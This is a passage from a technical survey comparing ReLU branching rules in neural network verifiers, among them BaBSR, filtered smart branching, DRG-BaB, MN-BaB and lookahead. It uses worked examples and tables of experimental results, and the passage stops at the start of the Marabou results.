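2. It replaces z with a stored function of x, using the lower function if the coefficient is positive and the upper one if it is negative.
3. It computes the minimum of the resulting linear function over the input box, and takes this as the estimate of the child's bound.

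BaBSR stops after the first step and discards the coefficient on z's inputs. In the running example, the stored functions are x1 + x2 for h1 and x1 − x2 for h2, and both are exact. Substituting them after a trial split of h1 gives 1.7 − 1.25·x1 − 0.75·x2 for the active child, with a minimum of −0.3, so the estimate now shows no improvement from the split in that child.

In deeper networks the result is still an estimate. The stored functions were computed at the start of the search, so they ignore later splits. They also use relaxations that the verifier chose to bound each neuron separately, and a full backward pass from the output could give tighter bounds by treating the layers together. Each estimate takes more arithmetic than BaBSR's because it involves every input dimension, but Shi and colleagues say that bounding the children still takes most of the running time.

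Shi and colleagues compared this score with BaBSR on twelve fully connected networks that classify small colour photographs. BaBSR was designed for ReLUs, so they wrote a generalised version that drops the same linear term. The requirements allowed each pixel to change by 1/255. They removed requirements that a plain backward pass could prove or for which an attack found a counterexample, and kept 100 for each network. The time limit was 300 seconds. The table gives the number proved for seven of the twelve networks.

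| Activation function | Layers × neurons per layer | No splitting | Generalised BaBSR | GenBaB's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 |
| Sigmoid | 6 × 200 | 39 | 41 | 49 |
| Tanh | 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 |
| Sine | 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 |
| Sine | 4 × 500 | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| GeLU | 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 |
| GeLU | 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 |

Over all twelve networks, the verifier proved 271 requirements without splitting, 361 with generalised BaBSR and 531 with the new score. Both scores were used with splits at the midpoint of the neuron's interval, so the difference between them comes from the choice of neuron. The new score did better on eleven networks and slightly worse on the largest GeLU network. The improvement was greatest for the sine activation, which bends several times over a wide interval.

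For ReLUs the evidence is much weaker. Shi and colleagues ran both scores on a small convolutional ReLU network, using 1,000 photographs.

| Branching rule | Requirements proved |
|---|---|
| Backup score only | 45.0% |
| BaBSR without backup | 45.6% |
| GenBaB's score without backup | 46.0% |
| BaBSR with backup | 46.2% |
| GenBaB's score with backup | 46.2% |

The better estimate proves four more requirements out of 1,000 without the backup score, but no more with it. Shi and colleagues think the backup score dominates the choice and hides the benefit of the better estimate. But the backup score alone did worse than either of the other scores, so the combination must matter too. The test could also show only small differences, because PRIMA, an earlier verifier that the paper used as a baseline, already proved 44.6% of the requirements.

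Shi and colleagues also compared GenBaB's score with α,β-CROWN's default ReLU rule, a descendant of BaBSR that tests a shortlist of candidates. For this comparison they split only ReLUs, although the networks also contain other nonlinear operations. On four transformer image classifiers, they proved the same number of requirements with either rule. On a benchmark for controlling electric power plants, where 22 requirements are provable, they proved 21 with GenBaB's score and 18 with the default rule.

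## Scores from gradients, constraint multipliers and failed counterexamples

BaBSR estimates how much a split will raise the bound. Another group of rules picks the ReLU whose relaxation error loosens the current bound the most, assuming that removing the largest error will help the most. The older rules in this group score a ReLU by its whole input range or by the constraints that determine the bound. Two recent ones measure the error at the single point where the bound is lowest and are the only ones that find the right split in the running example.

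### Neurify: the gradient of the output

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, introduced Neurify, a verifier that ranks unstable ReLUs by their influence on the output. The score of a ReLU with input z is the size of the output's gradient with respect to z:

score = |∂f/∂z|

One backward pass gives this gradient for every ReLU, so choosing a split takes about as much computation as it does in BaBSR. Neurify splits the ReLU with the largest gradient and passes both cases to a linear programming solver. If the solver can't verify a case, it returns an input that violates the requirement in the relaxation, and Neurify runs the real network on that input. If the network meets the requirement there, the counterexample is spurious, and Neurify splits another ReLU without using the counterexample to choose it.

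In the running example, f changes by up to 1 per unit of input to h1 and by up to 0.5 per unit of input to h2. Scoring by gradient therefore selects h1, which leads to the longer proof, with 5 subproblems.

The gradient also does not measure the size of the relaxation error. Suppose one ReLU has a gradient of 1 and pre-activation bounds of −0.01 and 10, and another has a gradient of 0.9 and bounds of −5 and 5. The upper line exceeds the first ReLU's output by at most 0.01 and the second's by up to 2.5. Neurify would split the first, although this removes almost no error.

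Wang and colleagues tested ReLU splitting on a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. When each pixel could change by up to 5 grey levels, Neurify's bounds alone left 58 of 100 images undecided, and splitting reduced this to 12. On fully connected digit networks, splitting ReLUs settled many more cases than halving the input ranges. These results show that splitting ReLUs helps, but not whether choosing them by gradient works better than other methods.

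### DeepSplit: errors that reach later ReLUs

Henriksen and Lomuscio (2021) also include the size of the relaxation error and its effect on later layers in the score. Their verifier, DeepSplit, runs a forward pass that records each ReLU's error separately, along with how much of it reaches each later neuron. If the relaxation's lower line is parallel to its upper line, the error is initially the upper line's intercept, −ul/(u − l).

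The paper distinguishes three effects of a split:

- The direct effect is that the ReLU's own error disappears from the output.
- The indirect effect is that later ReLUs get tighter pre-activation bounds, which shrinks their triangles too.
- The propagation effect is that the linear function passes through the exact ReLU instead of through the lower line.

The direct score is the amount by which the ReLU's error lowers the bound on f. The full score adds the indirect effect:

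score(j) = direct(j) + sum over later ReLUs k of a(j, k) · score(k)

Here a(j, k) estimates the fraction of k's error that splitting j would remove. Let e be the part of j's error that reaches k's input. If e is positive, it raises k's upper limit u, and a(j, k) = e/u. If e is negative, it lowers k's lower limit l, and a(j, k) = e/l. The verifier starts with the last hidden layer, which has no later ReLUs, and works backwards.

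For example, suppose a later ReLU has bounds of −1 and 3 and a score of 0.5. If an earlier ReLU contributes an error of −0.8 to its input, splitting the earlier one should raise the lower bound from −1 to −0.2. The estimated fraction is 80%, which adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the earlier ReLU's score. This is close to the actual reduction in the intercept, which would fall by 75%, from 0.75 to about 0.19. But if the error were +0.8, the estimated fraction would be 27%, while the intercept would fall by only 8%. The formula is accurate when a split nearly stabilises the later ReLU, but otherwise it overestimates the reduction.

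The running example has one hidden layer, so there is no indirect effect. The direct scores are the same as BaBSR's, 1 for h1 and 0.5 for h2, so DeepSplit also splits the wrong ReLU first. Henriksen and Lomuscio leave out the propagation effect because their experiments suggested that it matters little in ReLU networks. But it determines the outcome here, because it cancels the whole gain in the active child of h1.

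The forward pass provides the errors that the score needs, but backward passes often give tighter bounds, so DeepSplit runs both. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes the need for two bounding procedures as a drawback. Henriksen and Lomuscio report that DeepSplit was about 10 to 100 times faster than leading tools of the time and had 21–34% fewer timeouts. DeepSplit also had a new encoding of the split constraints and tighter relaxations, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the score.

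### MN-BaB: the multipliers of joint constraints

The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately. In the running example, it allows h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 at the corner (1, 1), although h1 + h2 never exceeds 2 in the real network. A multi-neuron constraint is a linear constraint on several ReLUs at once, which can rule out impossible combinations like this one. Here, h1 + h2 ≤ 2 is such a constraint.

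MN-BaB, the verifier by Ferrari and colleagues, builds these constraints into the backward pass with multipliers. A multiplier is a number γ ≥ 0 that sets how heavily the bound relies on a constraint. Since h1 + h2 − 2 is never positive, adding γ times this expression to f gives a valid lower bound. With γ = 0.5:

f ≥ 2.2 − h1 − 0.5·h2 + 0.5(h1 + h2 − 2) = 1.2 − 0.5·h1

Replacing h1 with its upper line gives 0.7 − 0.25·x1 − 0.25·x2, which has a minimum of 0.2. This one constraint proves the requirement without any split.

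On real networks the verifier usually still has to split, and the multipliers then help it choose. MN-BaB adjusts them by gradient ascent to make the bound as high as possible. A positive multiplier afterwards means that the constraint is active, in that it is holding the bound up. If constraint k has weight P(k, j) on the output of ReLU j and weight Q(k, j) on its input, the active constraint score is

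score(j) = | sum over k of γ(k)·P(k, j) | + | sum over k of γ(k)·Q(k, j) |

A high score means that the bound depends heavily on constraints involving that ReLU, and splitting it makes its part in them exact. The verifier has the multipliers from the bounding step, so it needs no further pass through the network. (In an earlier use of the same idea, Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, used the multipliers of a linear program to guide splits of the input box.)

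The constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2 weights both outputs equally, so h1 and h2 would both score 0.5. Two ReLUs can get different scores only if their constraints differ, and a ReLU with no active constraint scores zero.

Ferrari and colleagues tested the score on two residual networks that classify small colour photographs. The networks have the same architecture, but network B's training made it easier to verify. The table gives the share of 100 images for which MN-BaB proved robustness to pixel changes of 1/255, and the average time per image. Filtered smart branching tests a shortlist of candidates with trial splits.

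| Branching rule | Joint constraints | Network A proved | Network A time | Network B proved | Network B time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | yes | 39% | 13.2 s | 61% | 4.1 s |
| BaBSR | no | 42% | 247.1 s | 61% | 78.3 s |
| BaBSR | yes | 47% | 212.8 s | 63% | 65.5 s |
| Filtered smart branching | yes | 45% | 239.7 s | 64% | 67.0 s |
| Active constraint score | yes | 51% | 186.4 s | 65% | 52.0 s |

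With joint constraints in use, replacing BaBSR with the active constraint score verified four more images on network A and two more on network B. It had a larger effect on tree size, reducing the number of subproblems for about 75% of the requirements on network A and for all of them on network B. Ferrari and colleagues report a typical reduction of 10 to 100 times. Average times changed less because most of the time went to timeouts, which take equally long under either rule.

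The method had no such advantage on digit classifiers. On three of these networks, BaBSR verified between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points more of the first 1,000 images, and on one it took less than half the time. In these runs, both rules also considered how much computation each split would require. Ferrari and colleagues argue that larger, less regularised networks have more active constraints, which makes the scores more informative. The method therefore seems best suited to hard networks and to verifiers that compute joint constraints anyway.

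### DRG-BaB: the error at the failed counterexample

When a bound fails to prove a requirement, the verifier can find the input where the bound is lowest. If that input is a spurious counterexample, the difference between the bound and the real output must come from relaxation error. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, by Li, Song and Li (2026), uses this input to choose the next split.

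The idea comes from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, in which a verifier works on a simplified model and uses each spurious counterexample to decide where to add detail. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) applied it to smaller networks made by merging neurons. It separated the neuron whose merging had most distorted the values at the spurious counterexample. Li and colleagues' DRG-BaB keeps every neuron and refines the triangles instead.

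It finds the spurious counterexample x* from the linear function that the backward pass has already produced. For each input, x* takes the lower end of the interval if the coefficient is zero or positive and the upper end if it is negative. Let z* be the input that a ReLU receives at x*. The score is the gap between the upper line and the true output there, weighted by the backward coefficient v:

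score = max(v, 0) · (upper line at z* − max(z*, 0))

Li and colleagues call this gap the directional relaxation gap. In the running example, the linear function is 0.7 − 0.75·x1 − 0.25·x2, so x* = (1, 1).

| | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input z* | 2 | 0 |
| Upper line at z* | 2 | 1 |
| True output | 2 | 0 |
| Gap | 0 | 1 |
| Backward coefficient v | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0 | 0.5 |

DRG-BaB splits h2 and completes the proof with 3 subproblems. In a network like this one, with one hidden layer and only positive backward coefficients, the scores always add up to the difference between the real output at x* and the bound.

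The paper's example has two ReLUs with equal weights. The first has bounds of −2 and 18 and an input of 8 at x*, where the gap is 1. The second has bounds of −4 and 4 and an input of 0, where the gap is 2. A rule that prefers wide intervals would choose the first, but the second causes more error. This is a fair objection to ranking by width but a weaker one to BaBSR, which would also choose the second if there were no biases, because the intercepts are 1.8 and 2.

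A decision takes very little computation because the bounding step already produces the coefficients, and the verifier already evaluates the real network at x* to check for a true counterexample. Li and colleagues considered finding x* with a linear programming solver, which would be more exact. They rejected this because such solvers usually run on the CPU and would slow down a verifier that bounds thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU.

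The score counts only errors from the upper line. DRG-BaB is built into α,β-CROWN, which adjusts the slope of each lower line to improve the bound but cannot adjust the upper line. In an ablation, a version that counted both sides did far worse. On the requirements that both versions solved, the two-sided score needed 43,855 branches on average on a network called Base, compared with 578 for the one-sided score. On two others, Wide and Deep, the averages were 1,334 against 227 and 976 against 9. (The paper's overall figures do not match its figures for the separate networks, which are the ones given here.)

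### How DRG-BaB compares with BaBSR

Li and colleagues ran DRG-BaB, BaBSR and filtered smart branching on these three networks, which classify small colour photographs, and on a digit classifier. All the rules ran inside α,β-CROWN.

| Network | Rule | Mean branches | Median branches | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | BaBSR | 1,699 | 1 | 9.80 s |
| Deep | DRG-BaB | 8 | 0 | 7.07 s |
| Deep | Filtered smart branching | 6 | 0 | 10.27 s |
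| Wide | BaBSR | 33,533 | 5 | 25.18 s |
| Wide | DRG-BaB | 52,884 | 4 | 30.90 s |
| Wide | Filtered smart branching | 19,768 | 3 | 19.61 s |
| Base | BaBSR | 63,474 | 52 | 40.66 s |
| Base | DRG-BaB | 48,757 | 50 | 29.37 s |
| Base | Filtered smart branching | 34,936 | 32 | 26.11 s |
| Digits | BaBSR | 911 | 0 | 8.53 s |
| Digits | DRG-BaB | 996 | 0 | 9.64 s |
| Digits | Filtered smart branching | 651 | 0 | 8.40 s |

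The medians of DRG-BaB and BaBSR are almost the same on every network, so the large differences in their means come from a minority of hard requirements. On Deep, DRG-BaB's mean was smaller by a factor of about 200. On Wide, its mean was 58% higher because of a few very large trees, although it needed no more branches than BaBSR in 83% of cases. It also timed out slightly more often on Wide, on 4% of requirements compared with 3%. Filtered smart branching had the smallest mean trees on all four networks, but its trial splits made it the slowest on Deep.

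Another ablation replaced one part of the score at a time.

| Weight on the gap | Where the gap is measured | Mean branches, Deep | Mean branches, Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward coefficient | Spurious counterexample | 8 | 52,884 |
| Backward coefficient | Centre of the input box | 11 | 79,847 |
| Backward coefficient | Nowhere (intercept only) | 11,385 | 96,097 |
| Gradient of the real network | Spurious counterexample | 310,939 | 695,209 |

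Using the spurious counterexample gave smaller trees than using the centre of the box, but on Deep the difference was only 3 branches. Most of the improvement there came from measuring the gap at an actual input instead of using the intercept, which is the largest possible gap. On Wide, all four versions did worse on average than BaBSR.

The real network's gradient worked very poorly as a weight. A ReLU that is inactive at x* passes no gradient back, so earlier ReLUs can get a score of zero even when their errors matter to the bound. Neurify computes gradients over a range of inputs rather than at one point, so this result does not test it directly.

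### Solution-aware scoring for small integer programs

Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, use a similar score to choose a whole set of ReLUs at once. Their verifier computes bounds for one neuron at a time. For each target neuron, it encodes a few important ReLUs exactly, with a binary variable for each, and uses the triangle relaxation for the rest. Gurobi solves the resulting small integer program and does its own branching, so the verifier has to choose the ReLUs in advance. Each extra binary variable can double the work in the worst case.

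To rank the ReLUs, the verifier first solves one linear program with triangles on all of them. When it wants an upper limit on the target neuron t, this gives the highest value of t that the relaxation allows, along with an input z* and a relaxed output h* for every ReLU. For a ReLU in the layer just before t, with weight w on t, the solution-aware score is

score = w · (h* − max(z*, 0))

This is the same weighted gap as in DRG-BaB. If w is negative, the solver makes the output as small as possible, so h* equals the true output and the score is zero.

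For a ReLU one layer further back, the verifier follows the correction forward. Replacing h* with the true output changes the input of each ReLU in the next layer by some amount d. What happens next depends on that ReLU's weight on t:

- If the weight is positive, the solution puts the ReLU on its upper line, and its output changes by d times the slope u/(u − l).
- If the weight is negative, its output follows the true function and changes from max(z*, 0) to max(z* + d, 0).

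The score is the total reduction in t. Suppose the earlier ReLU has a gap of 0.5, its weight on the next ReLU is −1, and the next ReLU's weight on t is −1. Then d = 0.5. If the next ReLU has z* = 1, its output rises by 0.5, t falls by 0.5 and the score is 0.5. If it has z* = −1, it stays inactive and the score is 0.

Liao and colleagues compare this with scores adapted from BaBSR and from filtered smart branching. In an example of this form, where both ReLUs have bounds symmetric around zero, the adapted scores are 0.25 whatever the solution is, which is too high when the next ReLU is inactive and can be too low when it is active.

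Liao and colleagues prove that making a ReLU exact cannot improve the bound by more than the ReLU's solution-aware score. An exact ReLU can be in either phase, so this improvement equals the smaller of the two gains that strong branching would measure with the same linear program. In the running example, h1 has a score of 0, so at least one of its children will show no gain. The score of 0.5 for h2 matches the actual gain.

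The experiments on selection used a convolutional network with 16,634 ReLUs. For one photograph, Liao and colleagues measured the average width of the bounds on the neurons in the fourth layer. Solution-aware scoring with 10 binary variables gave bounds as tight as the adapted filtered smart branching score with 22. It needed 4 variables to match the bounds from 24 chosen by an older rule, which multiplies a ReLU's weight by the width of its interval. For a second photograph, the adapted score needed about three times as many variables as the solution-aware one. The difference in running time was smaller because many of the extra ReLUs the adapted score selects are irrelevant and hardly slow the solver.

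Their full verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then uses the integer programs on the images still undecided. On a digit network with 500 ReLUs, it left 13% of images undecided in an average of 46 seconds, while α,β-CROWN with a limit of 2,000 seconds left 50% undecided in an average of 1,026 seconds. On the 16,634-ReLU network, Hybrid MILP left 11% undecided in an average of 417 seconds, and α,β-CROWN left 20% in 373 seconds. The score explains only part of the difference, because a version of β-CROWN that also uses integer programs to tighten early layers left the same 13% undecided on the small network, though it took twice as long.

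### When the lowest point moves

A score computed where the bound is lowest describes the error at that point. Splitting the ReLU may move the lowest point, and the bound may then rise by much less than expected from the score.

For f = 0.2 − h1 − h2 + h3, the network used earlier to mislead strong branching, the linear bound is −0.8 everywhere, so every corner of the box is a lowest point. At each corner, the relaxation overstates one of h1 and h2 by 1 and is exact for the other. DRG-BaB takes the corner (−1, −1), gives h2 a score of 1 and splits it, but neither child's bound improves. In both children, the lowest point moves to a corner where the error is in h1.

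The rule still does well in this case. It recomputes the lowest point in each child, gives h1 a score of 1 and completes the proof with 7 subproblems. It would not split the ten extra ReLUs that caused strong branching to choose badly, because their scores are too small.

But the same behaviour can waste splits. Combine the running example with a copy of this second network that has its own inputs, y1 and y2:

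f = (2.2 − h1 − 0.5·h2) + (1 − g1 − g2 + g3)

Here g1 = ReLU(y1 + y2), g2 = ReLU(y1 − y2) and g3 = ReLU(y1 + 1). The second bracket has a lower bound of 0, so the bound on f is −0.3. Splitting h2 raises this bound to 0.2 in both children and completes the proof with 3 subproblems. Strong branching would find this split. DRG-BaB scores h2 at 0.5 and g2 at 1, so it splits g2 first, which doesn't improve the bound. It then splits g1 in both children and needs 7 subproblems.

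Moving lowest points might also explain the few very large trees on Wide, but Li and colleagues did not investigate their cause.

More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Liao and colleagues kept the same selected ReLUs but used the solution-aware scores to fix Gurobi's branching order in advance. With 45 binary variables, Gurobi took 252 seconds with its own order and 448 seconds with the solution-aware order. With 60, it took 306 and 971 seconds. An order based on the adapted filtered smart branching score took 281 seconds with 60 variables and gave a tighter bound than the solution-aware order. The test covers a single image, but Liao and colleagues have a clear explanation: the solution-aware scores are accurate for only one branch of the search, while Gurobi can change its order from branch to branch. DRG-BaB avoids this problem by computing a new lowest point, and new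 scores, for every subproblem.

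## Filtered smart branching and lookahead: trying a shortlist of splits

BaBSR and the rules in the previous section predict a split's effect without carrying it out. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses such predictions only to choose a shortlist, then tries each split on the list and keeps the one with the best result. This amounts to strong branching on a handful of candidates. De Palma and colleagues introduced FSB in 2021 as part of their verifier, BaDNB. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still describes FSB as the state of the art and builds on it. A newer method, lookahead branching, extends each trial to a second level of splits.

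### How FSB makes a decision

FSB chooses a ReLU in five steps:

1. It runs one backward pass to get the backward coefficient v of every ReLU, as BaBSR does.
2. It gives each unstable ReLU two scores, a modified BaBSR score and the backup score −c·max(v, 0).
3. In each layer, it shortlists the ReLU with the highest modified score and the ReLU with the highest backup score. These can be the same ReLU.
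4. For each ReLU on the shortlist, it computes a lower bound for the inactive child and another for the active child.
5. It splits the ReLU whose worse child has the highest bound.

FSB's last step applies the minimum rule from strong branching. BaBSB already used this rule to compare halves of the input box, and FSB makes it practical for ReLUs by testing only a few of them.

A network with five ReLU layers gives at most 10 candidates and 20 child bounds. These limits depend on the number of layers, not their width. With 3,000 unstable ReLUs, FSB still needs at most 20 bounds, while full strong branching needs 6,000.

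For each child, De Palma and colleagues compute one bound with CROWN and one with Wong and Kolter's method, then keep the better one. The two methods bound an unstable ReLU with the same upper line but different lower lines. With pre-activation bounds of −2 and 2, CROWN's lower line is z and Wong and Kolter's is 0.5z. At z = 2, CROWN's line is exact and the other is too low by 1. At z = −2, where the true output is 0, CROWN's line is too low by 2 and the other by 1. Neither method always gives the better bound, and running both means that 20 child bounds take 40 backward passes.

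This is much more than the single pass that BaBSR needs. De Palma and colleagues argue that the extra passes are acceptable because BaDNB's main bounding method already makes many passes for each child. For example, if bounding both children took 200 passes, 40 more to choose the split would add 20%. BaDNB also works on 100 to 1,600 subproblems at a time on a GPU and chooses all their splits before it bounds any of the children. With 10 candidates each, a batch of 100 subproblems requires 2,000 trial bounds, which the GPU can compute in parallel.

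The trials only approximate the final bounds on the children, which are usually tighter, so the ranking could change. BaDNB also computes pre-activation bounds only once, before the first split, so the trials miss part of the gain.

### The filter favours the larger gain

BaBSR scores a ReLU by the absolute value of the smaller of its two estimated gains. De Palma and colleagues write this score as

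BaBSR score = | max(0, v·b) − r·v·b + c·max(v, 0) |

For FSB's filter, they replace the first maximum with a minimum:

FSB score = | min(0, v·b) − r·v·b + c·max(v, 0) |

They say that this change favours splits that improve the bounds of both children rather than only one. Their own formula for the lower bound, which agrees with the derivation of BaBSR's score, implies the opposite. The expression between the bars is the negative of the inactive child's estimated gain when the first term is 0, and of the active child's when the first term is v·b. Taking the maximum therefore selects the smaller gain and taking the minimum selects the larger one, so the FSB score is the larger estimated gain. The table shows the effect on the three ReLUs from the section on BaBSR, each with l = −2 and u = 2.

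| ReLU | v | b | Estimated gain, inactive | Estimated gain, active | BaBSR score | FSB score | Backup score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

BaBSR gives the highest rank to A, which has an estimated gain in both children. FSB's filter gives it to C, which has a large estimated gain in one child and an estimated loss in the other.

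With this change, the absolute value can no longer turn a loss into a high score, because the larger estimate is never negative. FSB also gives positive scores to some ReLUs that BaBSR scores at 0. If C had a bias of 2, for example, its BaBSR score would be 0 but its FSB score would be 2.

However, the filter favours ReLUs with large biases. The FSB score equals the backup score plus a term that grows with the size of v·b. C ranks first because its bias of 3 exceeds its proven upper bound of 2, and BaBSR's estimates are least reliable in that case.

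These errors matter less in FSB than they would in BaBSR, because the filter only selects candidates for the trials. In the trials, FSB scores each candidate by its worse child, which favors splits that improve both children in a way the filter does not. A poor candidate usually wastes only two trial bounds, unless it takes the place of a better ReLU in the same layer.

### How long the shortlist should be

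The running example shows how this can happen. Both biases are zero, so the FSB and backup scores are identical, at 1 for h1 and 0.5 for h2. Because h1 has the higher score on both, FSB never tries h2. It splits h1 and needs 5 subproblems, even though its trial of h1 gives a bound of −0.3 in the active child, which is no improvement.

If the shortlist also included h2, the verifier would compare the worst bounds from the trial splits, −0.3 for h1 and 0.2 for h2. It would choose h2 and finish with 3 subproblems.

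α,β-CROWN uses a variant called k-FSB, which sets the length of the shortlist directly. Akinwande and colleagues describe it as the verifier's default branching rule. BaBSR proposes the k ReLUs with the highest scores, and trial bounds decide between them, so a decision takes 2k child bounds. With k = 1, the choice is the same as BaBSR's. If k is the number of unstable ReLUs, the rule becomes strong branching with quick bounds. Akinwande and colleagues say that a small k gives up a little quality in exchange for a much lower decision cost. In the running example, k = 2 is enough to find the right split.

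Some shortlists are much longer. For GenBaB on the power-plant benchmark, the settings published by zhouxingshi, in *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml*, allow 200 candidates.

A longer list can also lead to a worse choice. An example is the network on which strong branching did badly, f = 0.2 − h1 − h2 + h3, with its ten extra ReLUs whose splits each raise the bound by 0.01. Suppose the extra ReLUs have low BaBSR scores, while h1 and h2 each score 1. With k = 1 or k = 2, the verifier splits h1 and h2 first and needs 7 subproblems. With k = 3, one extra ReLU gets onto the list. Its trial split gives a bound of −0.79 in both children, compared with −0.8 for h1 and h2, so the verifier picks it. This repeats until the verifier has split all ten, and the tree grows to 8,191 subproblems, as it does with strong branching.

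### UPB: dropping the trials

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, try to avoid trial splits altogether. They consider the estimates from FSB's filter often unreliable, because the filter estimates changes in Wong and Kolter's bound and a modern verifier computes much tighter bounds. FSB compensates with trial splits, which in their view take a lot of computation.

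Their alternative, Upper Planet Bias (UPB), uses the backup score's formula but takes v from the bound that β-CROWN has already optimised for the current subproblem, rather than from a quick backward pass. The score is the amount by which the upper line's intercept lowers that bound, and UPB uses it as an estimate of the gain from splitting.

Scoring every ReLU this way takes about as much computation as one backward pass. The paper reports verification performance comparable to FSB's. But UPB has the same limitation as the other intercept scores. In the running example, v comes directly from the output weights, so optimising the bound does not change it, and UPB chooses h1.

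### Lookahead: trying two splits in a row

The failure with k = 3 has a different remedy, which is to look past the first split. Davis and colleagues borrow this idea from solvers for logic and integer programming and turn it into a general procedure:

1. A cheap score selects a few candidates.
2. The verifier splits the first candidate on trial and updates the bounds in both children.
3. In each child, a base rule such as BaBSR picks another ReLU, and the verifier splits that one too. This continues to a chosen depth.
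4. The verifier scores the subproblems at the end of the trial and combines their scores into one number for the candidate.
5. It restores its original state and tests the next candidate. After testing them all, it splits the one with the best number.

FSB is the special case with a depth of 1. Any rule that takes little compute can do the first step, and Davis and colleagues suggest that a trained model could too.

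At depth 2, each candidate has two children and four grandchildren, which makes 6 bound computations, so ten candidates require 60. The base rule chooses the second split, which takes far fewer computations than testing every pair of ReLUs, but each additional level still roughly doubles the work. The integer programming solver SCIP tests alternatives at the second level too, but its abbreviated mode is limited to at most 4 candidates at the first level and 2 at each deeper one. Looking two levels ahead then takes at most 40 linear programs.

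Davis and colleagues use lookahead only near the top of the search tree, where the choice of split matters most. The top five levels contain at most 31 subproblems, so looking ahead two levels for ten candidates in each needs at most 1,860 bound computations in the whole search. Below those levels, the verifier uses its ordinary branching rule.

### Scoring a simulated tree

Davis and colleagues added lookahead to α,β-CROWN and to Marabou, a verifier that runs on CPUs and combines logical case analysis with linear constraints. The two versions score trial splits differently.

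In α,β-CROWN, the score combines the immediate effect of a split with what happens next:

score = S0 + λ · S⁺S⁻ / (S⁺ + S⁻ + 1)

Here S0 is the score of the first split, and S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores of the next splits in its active and inactive children. The discount factor λ, set to 0.5, gives less weight to the second level. Davis and colleagues mention several measures of progress that could serve as the score. The examples below use the smaller of a split's two gains.

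In the network with ten extra ReLUs, splitting h1 gives no immediate gain, so S0 = 0. BaBSR then splits h2 in both children, which raises the bound from −0.8 to 0.2. S⁺ and S⁻ are therefore both 1, and h1 scores 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17. Splitting an extra ReLU first gives S0 = 0.01. BaBSR then picks h1 or h2, which gains nothing on its own, so the final score stays at 0.01. Lookahead therefore splits h1 and completes the proof with 7 subproblems, even with a shortlist from which k-FSB would choose a worse split.

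The running example shows why the formula includes S0. With only two unstable ReLUs, splitting h1 and then h2 produces the same four grandchildren as splitting h2 and then h1, so a score based only on the grandchildren's bounds would be the same for both orders. Splitting h2 has an immediate gain of 0.5 in both children, while splitting h1 has none in its active child. The full formula gives h2 a score of 0.5 and h1 a score of 0, so the verifier splits h2.

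Marabou's version counts how many other unstable ReLUs become fixed to one phase. If a trial split fixes a ReLUs in one child and b in the other, its balance score is

score = a·b / (a + b + 1)

Fixing 9 ReLUs in one child and 1 in the other gives a score of 9/11 (about 0.8), while fixing 5 in each gives 25/11 (about 2.3). The score is always below the smaller of the two counts, so a large count in one child cannot make up for a small count in the other. A split that fixes 100 and 10 scores 9.0, slightly less than one that fixes 20 and 20, which scores 9.8. The product score would rank the 100 and 10 split higher.

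At depth 2, the verifier applies the formula to each child's pair of grandchild counts, then to the two results. If one child's grandchildren have counts of 5 and 5 and the other's have counts of 9 and 1, the results are 2.27 and 0.82, and the candidate scores (2.27 × 0.82)/(2.27 + 0.82 + 1), or about 0.45.

Marabou looks for candidate ReLUs whose phase is most undecided. Davis and colleagues suggest selecting those with the highest value of max(u/l, l/u). As printed, this formula reverses the intended order. It gives −1 for bounds of −5 and 5 but −0.001 for bounds of −0.01 and 10, so a ReLU that is almost certain to be active ranks higher. With min in place of max, the formula would match their description.

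### Facts learned from the trials

Trial splits can also reveal the phase of other ReLUs. Suppose a network has an input x in [−1, 1] that feeds a ReLU, and a later ReLU has the input

z = 2·ReLU(x) − x

Here z is the absolute value of x, so it is never negative. But interval arithmetic treats the two terms separately and gives bounds of −1 and 3, which leaves the later ReLU unstable. A trial split on the first ReLU makes z equal to −x in the inactive child and x in the active child, so z lies between 0 and 1 in both. Since the two children cover the whole subproblem, the later ReLU is always active, and the verifier can fix its phase without splitting it.

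In general, the new lower limit on a ReLU's input is the smaller of the two children's lower limits, and the new upper limit is the larger of their upper limits. The ReLU is always active if the new lower limit is at least zero, and always inactive if the new upper limit is at most zero. Davis and colleagues call such conclusions lemmas. (Their proof sketch swaps the smaller and larger limits, but the theorem states them correctly.) Each candidate's trial gives its own limits, and the verifier can combine the tightest. The results hold for the current subproblem and all subproblems below it.

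Davis and colleagues use these lemmas in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where they consider the lemmas unsound, meaning the lemmas could lead to a false proof. Their reason is that tighter pre-activation bounds can make later bounds looser under CROWN and α-CROWN.

That reason seems to show only that a lemma may not help. A loose bound on a child is still valid, so the smaller of the two children's lower bounds is valid for the parent. If it is worse than the parent's existing bound, the verifier can keep the old one.

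### Results in Marabou

Davis and colleagues tested lookahead in Marabou with two base rules, BaBSR and pseudo-impact, which ranks ReLUs by their estimated effect on how far a candidate solution violates the network's constraints. Lookahead evaluated 10 candidates to depth 2 at the top five levels of the search tree, with a time limit of 30 minutes per problem. NAP contains requirements defined by patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, and NN4Sys contains networks used in computer systems. The other four rows cover digit classifiers, listed by hidden layers × neurons per layer.

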